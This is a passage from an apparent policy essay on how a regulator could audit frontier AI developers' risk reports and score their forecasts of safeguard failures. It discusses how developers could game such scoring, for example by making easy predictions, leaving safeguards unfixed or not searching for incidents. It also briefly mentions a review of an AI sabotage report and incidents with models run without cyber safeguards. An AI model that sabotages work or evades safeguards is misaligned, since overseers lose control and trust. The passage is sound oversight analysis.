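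The audits could follow the example of METR's reviews. Its review of the sabotage report assessed whether the information was adequate separately from whether the analysis was rigorous. Audits and checkable results would also support each other. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to use test results to adjust their model of how harm could happen, then use the model to decide what to test next.

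In the ten-month forecasting experiment, judging forecasters half on process and half on accuracy kept most of the benefits of both. A regulator should still be wary of adding the two grades together, because a developer could then make up for a missing scenario by predicting its benchmark scores well. Requiring developers to pass both parts would avoid this.

Results should also change the audit standard. After the incidents, Anthropic added tests based on them and set new requirements for outside partners that run its models without cyber safeguards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A regulator could turn lessons like these into rules for every developer, so that each one doesn't have to learn them from its own incident.

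The scores could also show which parts of the standard are worth keeping. If well-documented inputs turn out no more accurate than badly documented ones, auditors should give documentation less credit. But with only five developers, a correlation between audit grades and accuracy would have to reach about 0.88 to be distinguishable from chance, while the written signs of good forecasting had correlations with accuracy of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. If auditors graded 200 separate predictions instead, a correlation of 0.14 would be enough. The real threshold would be higher, because predictions by the same developer tend to be wrong together, but grading each input separately is clearly better than giving the whole file one grade.

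Somebody other than the developer should make these revisions. Zvi expects that if a model crossed a company's risk threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Sometimes the change might be justified. A regulator that revised the standard once a year, and never while a release was waiting, would at least separate the decision to change the standard from the decision to release a model.

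### Rare events, easy questions and hidden incidents

Skill at predicting test results may not carry over to catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost no help in deciding which long-range estimates to believe, and a developer's ability to predict its safeguard failures could be equally unhelpful in judging the last two inputs. The scores are more useful as a warning, because a regulator has reason to doubt the other inputs of a developer that is badly wrong about its own safeguards. A good record shows only that the developer knows its safeguards, so it shouldn't lower the estimate of catastrophic risk.

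Developers could also choose easy predictions. A developer that gives a 99% chance that last year's model will fail a very hard test will probably get an almost perfect score of 0.0002, but the prediction is too easy to show any skill. The auditor should therefore choose most of the questions, and the regulator should compare the developer's score with the scores of outsiders who answered the same ones. If the outsiders also said 99%, the developer has shown no special knowledge.

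Developers also partly control the results. A company that predicts a 30% failure rate and then improves its safeguards until the rate is 5% makes its prediction look inaccurate, so a scoring rule could reward it for leaving the safeguards alone. Testers can avoid this by attacking the version that existed when the developer made the prediction. The developer can still fix the product and make a new prediction for the new version.

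Analysts will tend to focus on whatever earns points, as people do in other jobs that are only partly measurable. If the regulator scores only cyber tests, analysts may neglect biological risks. If the regulator instead drew the scored questions at random from a long list, after the developer had submitted its analysis, it would be harder for analysts to prepare for some questions and ignore the rest. This wouldn't help with scenarios missing from the list.

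Counting incidents creates the worst incentive, because a developer can lower the count by not looking. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and published them. A company that had not searched would have had fewer incidents on its record. A regulator should therefore score incidents only where it can require every developer to search equally hard, and it should penalise a developer much more heavily for an incident that outsiders discover than for one the developer reports itself.
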